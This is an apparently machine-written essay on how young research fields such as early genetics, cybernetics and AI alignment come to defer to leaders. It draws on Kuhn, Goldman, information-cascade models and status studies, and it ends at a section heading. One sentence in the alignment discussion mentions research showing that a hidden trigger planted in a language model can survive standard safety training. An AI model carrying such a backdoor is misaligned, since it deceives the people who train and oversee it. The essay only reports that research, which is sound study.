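# How research communities without a shared paradigm decide whom to defer to: genetics, cybernetics and AI alignment

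## Young fields, deference and peer review

Deference in research means adopting a belief, method or research priority because someone else holds it, without checking the grounds oneself. All scientists do this often. A chemist does not re-measure atomic weights, and a biologist who runs a statistical test has seldom worked through its proof. This is mostly harmless in an established field, because other people have done the checking and researchers widely agree on how to check. A young field lacks that agreement. Its members may dispute which methods are sound and even what would count as progress, so they have trouble telling good work from bad, and many come to rely on a few people they consider unusually able.

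Genetics went through a period like this around 1900, when biologists disagreed about how heredity worked and how to study it. So did cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which mathematicians, engineers and physiologists took up in the 1940s. A current example is AI alignment, research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. Its first organisation dates from 2000, and researchers still argue over how much of the early agenda rested on evidence and how much on trust in the people who proposed it.

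### Fields before their first paradigm

The usual vocabulary for such fields comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he used "paradigm" for a past achievement that a scientific community accepts as the model for its further work. The achievement must be impressive enough to draw people away from rival approaches, and it must leave them plenty of problems to solve. Newton's *Opticks* did both for the study of light. Students then learn the field from the same worked examples and seldom disagree about fundamentals afterwards.

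Before Newton, the study of light was divided among competing schools. Some writers took light to be particles coming off bodies, others a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and others an interaction of the medium with something the eye sent out. Each school emphasized the phenomena its own theory explained best and made ad hoc adjustments for the rest. Because writers could not assume a common body of belief, each one rebuilt the subject from its foundations, chose observations freely, and wrote as much against the other schools as about nature. Kuhn insisted that these writers were scientists, but he thought their combined work was something less than science.

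Research on electricity in the early eighteenth century also lacked a shared paradigm, with almost as many theories as important experimenters. One group treated attraction and friction as basic and repulsion as a sort of mechanical rebound. Another treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic, and a third thought of electricity as a fluid running through conductors. These experimenters read each other's books but still did not agree on a theory.

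Kuhn thought more facts would not have helped much, because without a theory nobody knows which facts matter. Seventeenth-century compilers of natural histories listed heating by mixture, which later proved revealing, next to the warmth of dung heaps, which long remained too complicated to explain. Almost none of the early accounts of electricity mention that chaff bounces off a rubbed glass rod after being attracted to it. Researchers need some prior body of belief to select and criticise facts. If the facts do not contain it, it has to come from a current metaphysics, another science, or what Kuhn called "personal and historical accident". Kuhn was not writing about deference there, but the phrase could cover it. Who happened to arrive first, and whom the newcomers happened to admire, can determine what a young field treats as evidence.

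The schools usually disappear because one of them wins. The fluid theorists tried to bottle their electrical fluid, which led them to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's success in explaining the jar was the best argument for his theory, although the theory never quite accounted for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies. Kuhn thought that a paradigm has to look better than its competitors but never explains everything. The holdouts are then, in his words, "simply read out of the profession", which ignores their work from then on. Jean-Antoine Nollet, the most influential electrician on the Continent, lived to be nearly the last of his school. Consensus therefore forms partly by exclusion, and at the time it can be hard to tell whether the person excluded is a crank or is right.

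### Is alignment pre-paradigmatic?

Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic, a term from Kuhn. Dovetail, a group that works on mathematical theories of agents, gives the usual reason in its short definition *Pre-paradigmatic*: the field has no generally agreed set of concepts, theories or methods. According to the same definition, researchers do agree on a cluster of problems that need a paradigm, which is why many of Dovetail's projects try to find definitions.

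Another reason, peculiar to alignment, is that much of the field worries about AI systems more capable than any that exist, and researchers disagree about how much experiments on present systems reveal about them. Franklin's rivals could all examine a Leyden jar, but two researchers who disagree about whether a safety method will keep working on a far more capable system may have no shared experiment that would settle the question, and each can continue to consider the other's results irrelevant.

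The description has critics inside the field. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, denied that it fits mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a trained neural network performs. Sharkey argued that the area took nearly all its ideas and standards from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older study of networks of simple units. Researchers look for the inputs that most excite an artificial neuron, much as Hubel and Wiesel did with living neurons in 1959, and they disable parts of a network as neuroscientists disable parts of a brain. Sharkey also described a history that follows Kuhn's cycle on a small scale, with a first wave of work from about 2012, a crisis over neurons that respond to several unrelated things, a second wave from 2022, and signs of a new crisis in 2025.

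Sharkey also conceded that the answer depends on the frame, and that interpretability could fairly count as pre-paradigmatic if it is seen as a branch of machine learning. Adam Shai, replying to Sharkey, guessed that people who use the word mostly mean that the area currently has no *good* paradigm. He is probably right, but this is a weaker complaint than Kuhn's, since a field with a poor paradigm still has common standards that a newcomer can use to recognise competent work. Kuhn admitted in the preface to the book that the line between the pre-paradigm and post-paradigm periods was too schematic, because each of the competing schools works from something much like a paradigm.

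Empirical alignment work gives a related reason for doubt. In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, Dung pointed to studies that share techniques, such as training language models on human ratings of their answers, and make causal claims that other researchers then test and extend. One study found that the standard techniques sometimes fail to remove a hidden trigger for bad behaviour that experimenters had planted in a model. This looks like cumulative science. But Dung set aside formal and conceptual work, which includes most of the early alignment agendas, and granted that it is still unclear where the field's borders are or whether it has a single subject matter. So the label fits some parts of alignment much better than others, and it fits the field of 2005 or 2014 better than today's.

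Another objection to the term "pre-paradigmatic" is that its prefix suggests a paradigm is coming. Kuhn did not promise one. He called the road to firm consensus "extraordinarily arduous" and considered it an open question which parts of social science had reached it at all. The label can also excuse a lack of results. If a field is by definition at the stage before results, nobody in it can be faulted for having none, and funders who want pre-paradigmatic work give researchers little reason to leave that stage. The term is still useful for a field whose members do not yet share methods, exemplary results or standards for judging work, as long as readers don't take it as a prediction that they will.

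### Truth, method and priorities

A classic like the *Opticks* gave its readers a theory and, in Kuhn's account, also defined the field's legitimate problems and methods. Where no such work exists, people may take all three from a person instead, and these kinds of deference are worth distinguishing.

Deference about truth means accepting a claim on someone's word, such as that a trait passes to offspring in a certain ratio, or that AI will reach some level of ability within ten years. Deference about method means accepting someone's way of working, such as which organism to breed, whether to prefer proofs to experiments, or how rough an argument can be and still be published. Deference about priorities means accepting someone's view of which problems are worth working on.

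A student may think a professor's theory is false and still spend ten years working on the professor's problems with the professor's instruments. Mistakes in claims, methods and priorities also come to light at very different speeds. A false claim about peas will be exposed when someone grows them. A bad method can last longer, because people tend to judge its results by the standards that came with it. A bad priority may never come to light, because nobody sees what the neglected research would have found. Deference about priorities is therefore the hardest kind to assess afterwards, and in a field with few researchers and even fewer funders, it may well have the most influence on which research gets done.

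Deference can be reasonable, because nobody has time to check everything and a newcomer who trusts nobody will mostly repeat old mistakes. A person's independent impression is what they would believe on the evidence they have examined, before adjusting for what others think. Someone who keeps track of it can act on a better-informed person's view without misleading anyone. But when people pass on borrowed views as if they had reached them alone, listeners count one judgement several times. This happens across a whole community in an information cascade, where people copy earlier choices in turn and ignore their own evidence. The Matthew effect, by which recognition goes to those who already have it, helps determine whose judgement they copy.

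### Choosing between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman set out the standard version of the problem of how an outsider can choose well between experts in *Experts* (2001). He imagined a novice facing two putative experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinions on the subject firm enough to use and cannot become an expert in time. Scientists judging their colleagues are better off, since they can compare a colleague's claims with their own views and then use the colleagues who pass to assess others. Members of a young field are somewhere in between. They have opinions, but nobody has tested them, so rating colleagues by whether they share those opinions mainly finds people who think alike.

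A young field may not have any experts. For Goldman, an expert in the strong sense must hold a substantial body of true beliefs about the main questions of a subject and have the skill to answer new ones. Being slightly less wrong than everybody else is not enough. An expert in a weaker sense knows the existing evidence and arguments and what prominent people think of them. A young field can have plenty of experts in the weaker sense and none in the strong sense, and a newcomer will find it hard to tell which kind they are listening to.

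Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

- the arguments the two experts give
- the agreement of other experts with one side or the other
- appraisals of the two by other experts, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

A young field has plenty of arguments but not much else. A novice usually cannot judge their premises, but Goldman thought that how a debate goes could still be informative. If one expert answers every point and the other leaves objections standing, the first probably knows more. He warned that quickness and polish are much weaker signs, because people can acquire them without the knowledge. This warning matters in a field that argues mostly in talks, essays and online posts, where verbal ability is easy to see and may be nearly all a newcomer has to go on.

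The agreement of other experts is worth less than it seems, and Goldman showed why with some simple probability. Suppose X believes a hypothesis H, and then Y turns out to believe it too. The strength of the combined evidence is the probability that both would believe H if it were true, divided by the probability that both would believe it if it were false. That ratio splits into two factors:

[P(X believes H | H) ÷ P(X believes H | not-H)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, and H) ÷ P(Y believes H | X does, and not-H)]

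If Y follows X blindly, then Y agrees whether H is true or false, so both probabilities in the second factor are 1 and the factor drops out. It also drops out if Y follows X only some of the time, provided Y is just as likely to follow X into an error as into a truth. In an invented example, X believes a true claim of this type with probability 0.6 and a false one with probability 0.3, so X's belief favours H by two to one. A follower who agrees 80 per cent of the time whether or not H is true leaves the ratio at two to one, and so do fifty such followers. A colleague who would agree 80 per cent of the time if H were true but only 40 per cent if it were false raises the ratio to four to one. Whether Y's agreement adds evidence depends on whether Y had some chance of catching X's mistake, either by a separate route to the question or by going critically through X's reasons.

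In *When experts disagree*, Coady replied that the principle behind this does not hold in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle could fail, for example, if followers were good at picking whom to follow, because the size of a following would then be evidence about the leader. But in a young field, followers have to choose their leader with the same poor evidence as everyone else.

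Credentials also depend on agreement, because an institution that awards a degree certifies that the holder has mastered what it considers fundamental. A new field has no degrees of its own, so it can only use those of neighbouring fields, and researchers can then dispute whether a doctorate in zoology, or in machine learning, is the right training.

Outsiders can more easily see researchers' interests. Goldman cited a study of published research on new cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. A bias shared by a whole research community is much harder to detect because the community contains no unbiased group for comparison. Everyone who works in a new field has some interest in the field being important, and Goldman thought a community competing for money might adopt lax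 standards for reporting its results.

He considered track records perhaps the best evidence. They work because novices may later be able to check a statement they can't check today. Only an astronomer can say now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things, where lucky guesses are unlikely, must know something. An expert verified this way can vouch for others and train students, so a few good track records make the credentials and agreement of many other people meaningful as evidence.

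A new field lacks this foundation because its leading figures have made few predictions that can be checked yet. If the field is about controlling machines that do not exist yet, the important predictions may be tested too late to be useful. Credentials and agreement then have no track record behind them. Novices are left with the experts' arguments, which they judge badly, and any record the experts have in neighbouring subjects. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* rejects the search for this type of solution. Goldman was less pessimistic, but he relied mainly on track records.

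### How recent peer review is

An obvious remedy is peer review, in which a journal, conference or funder has other specialists assess work before accepting or funding it. The absence of peer review from a field is a warning sign today, but it wasn't for most of the history of science.

Peer review became systematic long after Henry Oldenburg started the *Philosophical Transactions* of the Royal Society in London in 1665, but scholars disagree about whether the idea dates from then. Baldwin (2020), in *Peer Review*, traced the popular story that peer review began with the journal to a 1971 sociology paper that misunderstood or misdated some of Oldenburg's letters. Oldenburg kept such tight control of the journal that contemporaries sometimes called him its author. The sociologist Yves Gingras disagrees with Baldwin's account. Gingras (2017), in *Peer review as conflict*, cited the Society's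 council minutes of March 1665 and argued that establishing the idea of peer review is different from applying it systematically.

In 1831 the polymath William Whewell proposed that two fellows of the Royal Society write a signed public report on each paper. Whewell and the mathematician John Lubbock went first, and they disagreed so sharply about the paper that they struggled to draft a report both would sign. The Society continued the reports but made them confidential. At first a referee only advised the editor on whether a paper might embarrass the journal. Later in the century, as complaints about bad papers grew (the physiologist Michael Foster wrote of "veritable sewage thrown into the pure stream of science"), scientists came to see the referee as a gatekeeper. Baldwin notes that many journals relied on a small number of prominent men as referees, which gave an inner circle great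 power over what was published. Refereeing of that kind can as easily entrench deference as check it, and the biologist William Bateson's report on a rival's paper later became a grievance in British genetics.

Many important journals did without referees. *Nature* and the *Philosophical Magazine* left decisions to their editorial staff well into the twentieth century, powerful editors made the decisions in German physics, and the French Academy of Sciences skipped outside reports to save time. In 1936 Albert Einstein was indignant to learn that the *Physical Review* had shown his manuscript to an anonymous specialist, and he resolved to publish elsewhere. Funding worked similarly. The Rockefeller Foundation generally let its own employees choose whom to support, whether or not they understood the science.

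The change came after the Second World War, partly because of workload. By the 1950s the editorial board of *Science* was no longer willing to referee hundreds of technical papers itself. Peer review's rise in prestige had more to do with politics. American federal spending on research grew 25-fold between 1948 and 1953, and in the 1970s several members of Congress attacked National Science Foundation grants as frivolous and demanded more control over them. At hearings in July 1975, scientists and officials defended review by colleagues as indispensable to science. *In Referees We Trust?* (Baldwin, 2026) argues that the success of this defence turned an optional process into a supposed guarantee of quality. Other countries followed, partly so that their journals could keep American authors. In 1989 *The Lancet* was still complaining that Americans asked far too much of peer review, but by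 the 1990s few journals or funders anywhere still resisted it.

Fields without systematic outside refereeing were ordinary in 1900 and in 1950 but are unusual now, which limits how far early genetics or cybernetics can be compared with alignment. Geneticists who published through friendly editors were doing what physicists did, and their contemporaries drew no conclusion from it. An alignment researcher who publishes on a forum departs from what scientists in neighbouring fields expect, and may lose readers who would have had useful objections. New alignment journals are partly an attempt to win those readers back.

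It is also unclear how much the older fields lost. A British parliamentary inquiry of 2011, which Baldwin quotes, found "little solid evidence" that peer review works. Referees also need common standards, which pre-paradigmatic fields lack. Referees from one school may simply enforce its views, while referees from several may disagree, as Whewell and Lubbock did. Claims can also be checked by a rival laboratory, a funder with its own sources, or an experiment that anyone can repeat, so it is more useful to ask whether a field had any of these than whether it had referees.

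### Four questions for each case

Whether deference helped or harmed a field depends on the answers to four questions, which can come out differently for truth, method and priorities.

1. Did later work bear out the view that people deferred to? This is the natural place to start, but a correct answer may have been luck, and people remember the leaders who turned out to be right.

2. Could evidence have dislodged the view while people still held it? Here one looks for results that would have counted against it, for someone in a position to produce them, and for signs that the leaders changed their minds when such results appeared.

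3. What did it crowd out? Nobody can observe the research that did not happen. There are traces, however, such as a topic that people dropped and later revived, or able researchers who left because their questions had no standing.

4. Could dissenters find money and readers elsewhere? Kuhn's holdouts either worked in isolation or attached themselves to some other group. A dissenter with another department, journal or patron to turn to can keep a rejected idea alive until someone tests it, whereas in a field with one main funder and one main meeting place the same idea may vanish without anyone having shown it to be wrong.

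## How deference forms and becomes fixed

A good idea can vanish from a field even if everyone in it is sensible and wants only to be right. In 1992 three economists showed how, with a model simple enough to work through by hand.

### Information cascades

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another whether to adopt or reject something. Each person has a private signal, which is evidence that nobody else sees and that is more likely to be right than wrong. Each also sees what everyone before them chose, but not why. A cascade starts when a person would make the same choice whatever their own signal was.

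In one of their examples, a referee who learns that another journal rejected a paper has some reason to reject it too, and a third referee who hears of two rejections has more reason. A good paper could become unpublishable this way even if every referee is careful.

Suppose newcomers to a young field decide one after another whether to join a research programme that is in fact worth joining, and each newcomer's private signal is right 70 per cent of the time. The first three are Ann, Bob and Carol, names taken from the survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021).

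Ann has only her signal, so she joins with probability 0.7. Bob can work out Ann's signal from what she did. If his signal matches hers, he does the same as Ann, but if it differs, the two signals cancel and he tosses a coin. The probability that both join is therefore 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), or 0.595. The probability that both stay out is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 0.195. In the remaining 21 per cent of cases, only one of them joins.

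If Ann and Bob both join, Carol joins whatever her signal is. Two joiners are about three times as likely if the programme is good as if it is bad (0.595 against 0.195), so even with an unfavourable signal of her own, the odds are still about 1.3 to one that it is good. Dan, who is next, learns nothing from Carol's choice because she would have joined anyway. He is in the same position as she was, so he joins too, and so does everyone after him. If Ann and Bob split, their choices cancel out and Carol decides as if she were Ann. Eventually the two people in a pair agree, and the chance that they agree on the right answer is 0.595 ÷ (0.595 + 0.195), or about 75 per cent.

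So the community is right about 75 per cent of the time, however large it grows, compared with 70 per cent for Ann alone. If a hundred people had voted independently on their own signals, the majority would have been right more than 99.99 per cent of the time. The community had the information, but people's choices stopped revealing it almost at once. The order of arrival also matters. Everyone joins if two favourable signals come before two unfavourable ones, but no one joins if the order is reversed. This is one way to get a founder effect, the lasting influence of a field's first members on its topics and assumptions.

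A leader who is slightly better informed than everyone else makes the community less accurate. Suppose everyone knows that Ann's signal is right 71 per cent of the time and everyone else's 70. Ann's evidence always outweighs Bob's, so he no longer has a tie to break and simply copies her. The whole community is then right 71 per cent of the time instead of 75. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that everyone after Bob would do better if Ann were slightly less well informed than they are. According to the Talmud, the judges of the ancient Sanhedrin voted in inverse order of seniority, which avoids the problem. A research field can hardly do the same, because its founders come first by definition.

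The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that people see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. If Dan could also see the earlier signals, evidence would accumulate and people would eventually settle on the right answer. The second is that choices are too coarse to reflect small differences in evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* explains that cascades do not form if every action shifts at least slightly with the person's private evidence, because later people can then infer that evidence. Researchers who publish their data and state how confident they are come close to violating both assumptions. But a doctoral student either joins a programme or doesn't, and few people write down their reasons. The model therefore fits deference about priorities rather better than deference about truth.

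In theory a cascade is also fragile. Everyone in it knows that it rests on a couple of signals, so one piece of public evidence, even if weaker than a single private signal, can break it after thousands have joined. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that, among sequences of a thousand people whose private signals are right 75 per cent of the time, 81 per cent end in the right cascade without public evidence, 86 per cent with an average of one public signal, and 98 per cent with an average of ten. An established field gets public signals all the time from experiments whose meaning nobody disputes, but a pre-paradigmatic field gets few because its members dispute what the results mean.

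### Counting the same evidence twice

Real followers may not know they are in a cascade. In *Naïve herding in rich-information settings* (2010), Eyster and Rabin modelled people who assume that each earlier choice reflects only that person's own information. Such people give the first movers far too much weight and become fully confident even when they are wrong. Because they treat each follower's choice as independent evidence, a small piece of contrary evidence does not change their minds.

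*An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2015) tested for this error with 168 students at University College London. Each student received a number from 100 simulated coin flips, saw the earlier students' entries, and tried to enter the sum of their own number and all the earlier numbers. When students moved one at a time, they only had to add their number to the last entry. Three quarters did so, and the students earned 76 per cent of the possible money, compared with 71 per cent for someone who ignored everyone else.

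The other students moved four at a time, which made the task much harder. All four entries in the second round already contained the first round's numbers, so a student in the third round had to add up the second-round entries and then subtract three times the first-round total. Some students subtracted, but most did not subtract enough. Their entries became far too large or too small, and on average they would have earned more by ignoring everybody else. Research communities probably resemble this version more than the single-file one, because a newcomer hears the same view from several colleagues who have all read the same founder.

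### Status that feeds itself

People also have to choose whom to follow, and much of the evidence they use is other people's regard. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the best-known account in 1968. Merton, in *The Matthew Effect in Science*, drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with American Nobel laureates, who kept remarking that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work. It happened when a famous and an obscure scientist wrote a paper together, and when two such people made the same discovery separately. One laureate admitted to probably getting credit now for things other people had figured out. Merton named the pattern after the verse in Matthew's gospel about those who have receiving more. (He later wrote that the paper should have carried Zuckerman's name as well as his own.)

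Merton thought the effect unjust to young scientists but possibly useful to science, because a famous name gets people to read a new idea they might otherwise miss. Any one chemist read only about half of one per cent of the articles in chemistry journals, and about half of the reports in the core psychology journals reached 1 per cent of psychologists or fewer. One laureate described the dilemma this created over a student's paper, which might go unread without the laureate's name but would bring the student too little credit with it.

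The interviews cannot show how large the effect is, because famous scientists may simply do better work. In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) separated the effect of fame from the quality of the work by studying biomedical scientists who won prestigious appointments as Howard Hughes investigators. They looked only at papers published before the appointment, since it could not have improved them. They paired each paper with one by a scientist who had won other early-career prizes, from the same journal and year and with almost the same number of citations up to the appointment, and then tracked later citations to both.

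The overall effect was small. Papers from two or more years before the appointment gained little or nothing in the year-by-year comparisons. Papers from the year just before it gained about 24 extra citations over the next ten years, while the matching papers averaged 68. But the gain went mainly to papers that covered novel subjects or drew on distant fields, and it was about twice as large in less prestigious journals. Readers relied on the author's status when they had trouble judging the work. In a young field nearly every paper is hard to judge, so the modest average for biomedicine probably understates the effect in such a field.

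Reviewers also defer to well-known authors. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent reviewers the same finance paper but varied which author's name, if any, they saw. Of the reviewers who saw only the name of a Nobel laureate, 23 per cent recommended rejection, compared with 48 per cent of those who saw no name and 65 per cent of those who saw only the name of the laureate's little-known co-author. Hiding names may not prevent this in a field of a few dozen people, because reviewers can often guess who wrote a paper.

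In *The Origins of Status Hierarchies* (2002), the sociologist Roger Gould proposed a reason why one person doesn't end up with all the regard, even though regard attracts more regard. In his model, people decide how much regard to show someone partly by their own judgement of that person's quality and partly by how much regard others already show. This feedback alone would exaggerate small differences without limit. But people also dislike giving regard that they don't get back, and a very popular person cannot return everyone's. The hierarchy therefore settles where the top people receive more regard than their quality warrants, but not all of it. The dislike of unreturned regard may be a weak limit in a field whose members know its leader mostly through his or her writing, because readers don't expect an author to admire them back.

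Nobody can rerun the history of a field to see whether the same people would rise again, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts did the equivalent for pop songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 unknown songs and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of bands and songs, and their choices gave a measure of each song's appeal. The researchers divided the others at random among eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Each world's download counts started at zero.

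Download shares were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. The same song could also do well in one world and poorly in another, and both effects grew when the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them on the screen. The best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well, but almost any other result was possible. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the true popularity ranking. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, though the very best songs recovered in the long run.

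Unlike teenagers choosing music, researchers can sometimes check what they are judging, as with a theorem. Where they cannot, the experiment is a fair warning about hindsight, because the winners within any single world looked like natural winners. A historian who sees one history of a field and finds an able person at its head learns little more than that the person was probably not among the worst candidates.

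### Colleges, clusters and reputations

In the cascade model, people watch everyone who came before them, but researchers mostly hear from people they know. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price revived the old name "invisible college" for an informal group of perhaps a hundred people who send each other unpublished work, meet at the same conferences and together set the direction of a speciality. People outside the group rely on the journals, so they always learn of new work a year or two late.

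In *Invisible Colleges* (1972), Diana Crane used questionnaires and publication records to look for networks among rural sociologists who studied how farming innovations spread and among mathematicians who worked on finite groups. In both areas, a few very productive people had many students and collaborators, and they connected researchers who otherwise had little to do with each other. News spreads quickly through such a network, as do the central people's opinions about which problems matter, so a newcomer who asks three members for advice may hear the same person's opinion from all three.

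The sociologist Nicholas Mullins described how groups like this grow, with the phage group in molecular biology as his main example. At first a few scattered people share an interest. They begin to correspond and form a network. The network then becomes a cluster, in which a leader and students work closely together at one or two places. They often have a name for themselves and feel at odds with their parent discipline. If the cluster succeeds, its members take jobs elsewhere and the group becomes an ordinary speciality with journals and posts. Deference is probably strongest in the cluster, because the same few people teach the students, judge their work and recommend them for jobs, and this arrangement continues if the cluster never disperses.

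In *The Intellectual and Social Organization of the Sciences* (1984), Richard Whitley explained why some fields depend much more on personal judgement than others. He treated sciences as organisations in which people work for reputation among their colleagues, because reputation brings jobs and money. Colleagues can assess a paper by impersonal rules, without knowing its author, when methods are standard and results are predictable, but they rely on personal knowledge of who is good when results are uncertain and open to several readings. If researchers in such an uncertain field also need the approval of a few people who control posts or journals, Whitley expected the field to split into schools, each under its own leader. British social anthropology was one of his examples. His account is close to Kuhn's picture of competing schools before a paradigm, but it adds jobs and money, which help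 explain why a school can survive after the arguments for it have lost support.

### When a leader dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studies 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. It compares their subfields with similar ones whose leading scientists had not died.

After a star scientist died, the star's former collaborators published less in the subfield. People who had never worked with the star published about 8 per cent more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Many of them came from other areas and built on a different literature, so the increase did not come only from existing rivals. Very few of the stars had held positions that let them block papers or grants. Outsiders seem mostly to have stayed away by choice, though they found it harder to enter where the star's collaborators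 were close-knit or held influential posts.

This is the best evidence that deference can become so fixed that it shifts only when the leader is gone, though it concerns which questions researchers pursue more than which claims they accept. The new authors generally worked on neglected topics rather than refuting the star. But citations measure attention, and the papers that collaborators no longer produced were a real loss. The life sciences also have shared methods and several sources of funding. Outsiders may find it harder to enter a field that has neither, even after a leader dies.

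### Sparse and dense networks

If the problem is that people copy each other, talking less might help. The philosopher Kevin Zollman tested this idea in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) by simulating doctors who choose between an old treatment, which they know works half the time, and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, the doctors give patients whichever treatment currently looks better to them, share the results with certain colleagues, and take those colleagues' results into account.

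Only doctors who use the new treatment produce results about it. An unlucky early run may persuade a doctor to give it up, and if all doctors see all results, it can persuade everyone. No new evidence then arrives to correct the mistake. If the doctors are arranged in a ring and hear only from their two neighbours, someone on the far side may still be using the treatment when its results improve. Zollman found that the ring reached the truth more often than the fully connected community, but took longer.

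Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) uses stomach ulcers as an example of researchers abandoning a correct idea too early. Some early researchers suspected bacteria, but a large study in 1954 failed to find any, and most people dropped the idea until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the early 1980s. They were right, and won a Nobel Prize for it. Zollman also found that stubbornness can have the same benefit as a sparse network, in which researchers see few of each other's results, because stubborn doctors keep testing a treatment after a run of bad results. But a community that is both sparse and stubborn does badly, since it may take far too long to agree.

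In a 2017 reply, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor argued that sparse networks have an advantage only in a small part of the model's range, where the community is small, the two options are nearly equal and each round brings little data. With more people or clearer evidence, communities of both kinds nearly always find the truth, and dense ones find it faster. They therefore warned against telling scientists in general to communicate less. A pre-paradigmatic field is small and has weak evidence, so it may well lie in the range where Zollman's result holds. But the doctors in his model all agree on what counts as a cure, and researchers in a field without shared standards don't have that kind of agreement.

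An experiment with people gives the idea some independent support. In *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*, Dasaratha and He (2019) had 1,040 people guess in sequence which of two states was true. Each person had a private signal and saw the guesses of some earlier participants. The chance of seeing any given earlier guess was 25 per cent in sparse networks and 75 per cent in dense ones. Someone using only the private signal would be right 69 per cent of the time. The last eight people in each group of 40 beat that by 8.7 percentage points in sparse networks but only 4.1 in dense ones.

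The mechanism differs from Zollman's, because nobody here had to choose which evidence to collect. People in the dense networks saw many guesses that all derived from the same early ones and treated them as independent. When Dasaratha and He had the first 32 people guess from their private signals alone, the effect reversed, and the last eight did better in the dense condition (72.5 per cent right against 68.2). So more communication helped when people shared views they had formed on their own. This is a reason for a research community to ask people to form and state independent impressions first, which is a smaller sacrifice than keeping them apart.

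### What deference is good for

Most people in simple experiments defer too little. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker 2010) combined 13 experiments on social learning and found that when following others would have been the better choice, participants failed to do so more than half the time. On average, they went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were better than two to one, although anything above even odds should have been enough. This is compatible with the evidence on double counting, because people can give too little weight to one well-informed colleague and too much to a crowd repeating what one colleague said.

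Deference also allows a division of labour. When a group accepts one person's list of problems, its members can divide the problems among themselves, use common terms and build on each other's partial results. The group can also move quickly, which matters if the field is working against a deadline. Zollman's fully connected communities made more mistakes than those arranged in a ring but reached agreement sooner, and which arrangement is better depends on how harmful delay is.

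The third benefit is persistence. A new line of research usually looks bad at first, and someone who judged it only on early results would often be justified in leaving. Followers who trust a leader may stay long enough to find out whether it works. Overconfidence can have a similar effect. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* describes people who overrate their own signals and so act on them when others would copy. They may not benefit from this themselves, but they reveal information that everyone after them can use.

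Persistence helps the wider community only if other groups are persisting with something else. Five schools that each defer to their own leader will explore five approaches, while a single school of the same total size will explore only one. The five schools may also explore better than a crowd of independent thinkers who all move towards whatever currently looks best. A high level of deference is therefore less alarming in a field with several leaders, several funders and rivals who read each other's work.

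### Benson-Tilsen's list

Alignment researchers have also written about deference. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who did research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest alignment organisation, published a short list of eleven dangers, *Dangers of deference* (2022), without citing research for any of them. He granted that deferring often makes sense, because other people know more and specialisation is valuable. He recommended deferring "inquisitively", by treating someone's opinion as a prompt to investigate.

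There is good evidence for three concerns about deference. The first is that a group of deferrers counts the same evidence several times over, as experiments by Eyster and colleagues and by Dasaratha and He show. The second is that deferrers' beliefs and actions are too alike, so the group fails to explore worthwhile possibilities. The cascade model predicts this, and the star-death study is consistent with it. The third is that these problems get worse when people choose whom to follow by how many followers someone already has. Something close to this happened in the music market, where visible popularity made success more unequal and less predictable.

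Other claims by Benson-Tilsen have partial support. He argued that people who intend to defer anyway have less reason to seek information, and in economists' models, people copy others more when private evidence is costly to get. He also argued that when people direct money according to opinions they have taken from others, they create openings for hype, fraud and power-grabbing. The false song rankings in *Leading the Herd Astray* make the claim about hype plausible but provide little evidence about fraud or power-grabbing.

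He claims that borrowed opinions are hard to update because they come without the reasoning that produced them. Whether this is true depends on what followers understand. In the original cascade model, followers know how little evidence there is, so they change their minds easily. Followers who mistake copied opinions for independent judgements don't change their minds easily, and the experiments suggest that such followers are common.

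The only evidence for the remaining items is Benson-Tilsen's experience and the reader's own. He thought that acting on borrowed opinions is discouraging, that deference leads to more deference, and that followers may adopt a leader's public pose. He also thought that followers can come to believe what a leader says for public relations, or what they wrongly infer from the leader's behaviour. None of the studies above tested these claims, though the last is easy to believe. People in a cascade also guess at beliefs from behaviour, and in both cases the solution is to ask the person what they think and why.

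Readers of the list disagreed about how much to defer. One thought that delegating one's beliefs to mainstream thinkers, though not to contrarians, is much more efficient. That is little help in a field that has no mainstream yet. Another suggested that people who want to make discoveries should defer to others about what is worth investigating and judge for themselves what is true. This would protect them from a leader's false claims, but if everyone did it and trusted the same leader, they would all investigate the same few questions.

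## British genetics, 1900 to 1918: Bateson against Pearson and Weldon

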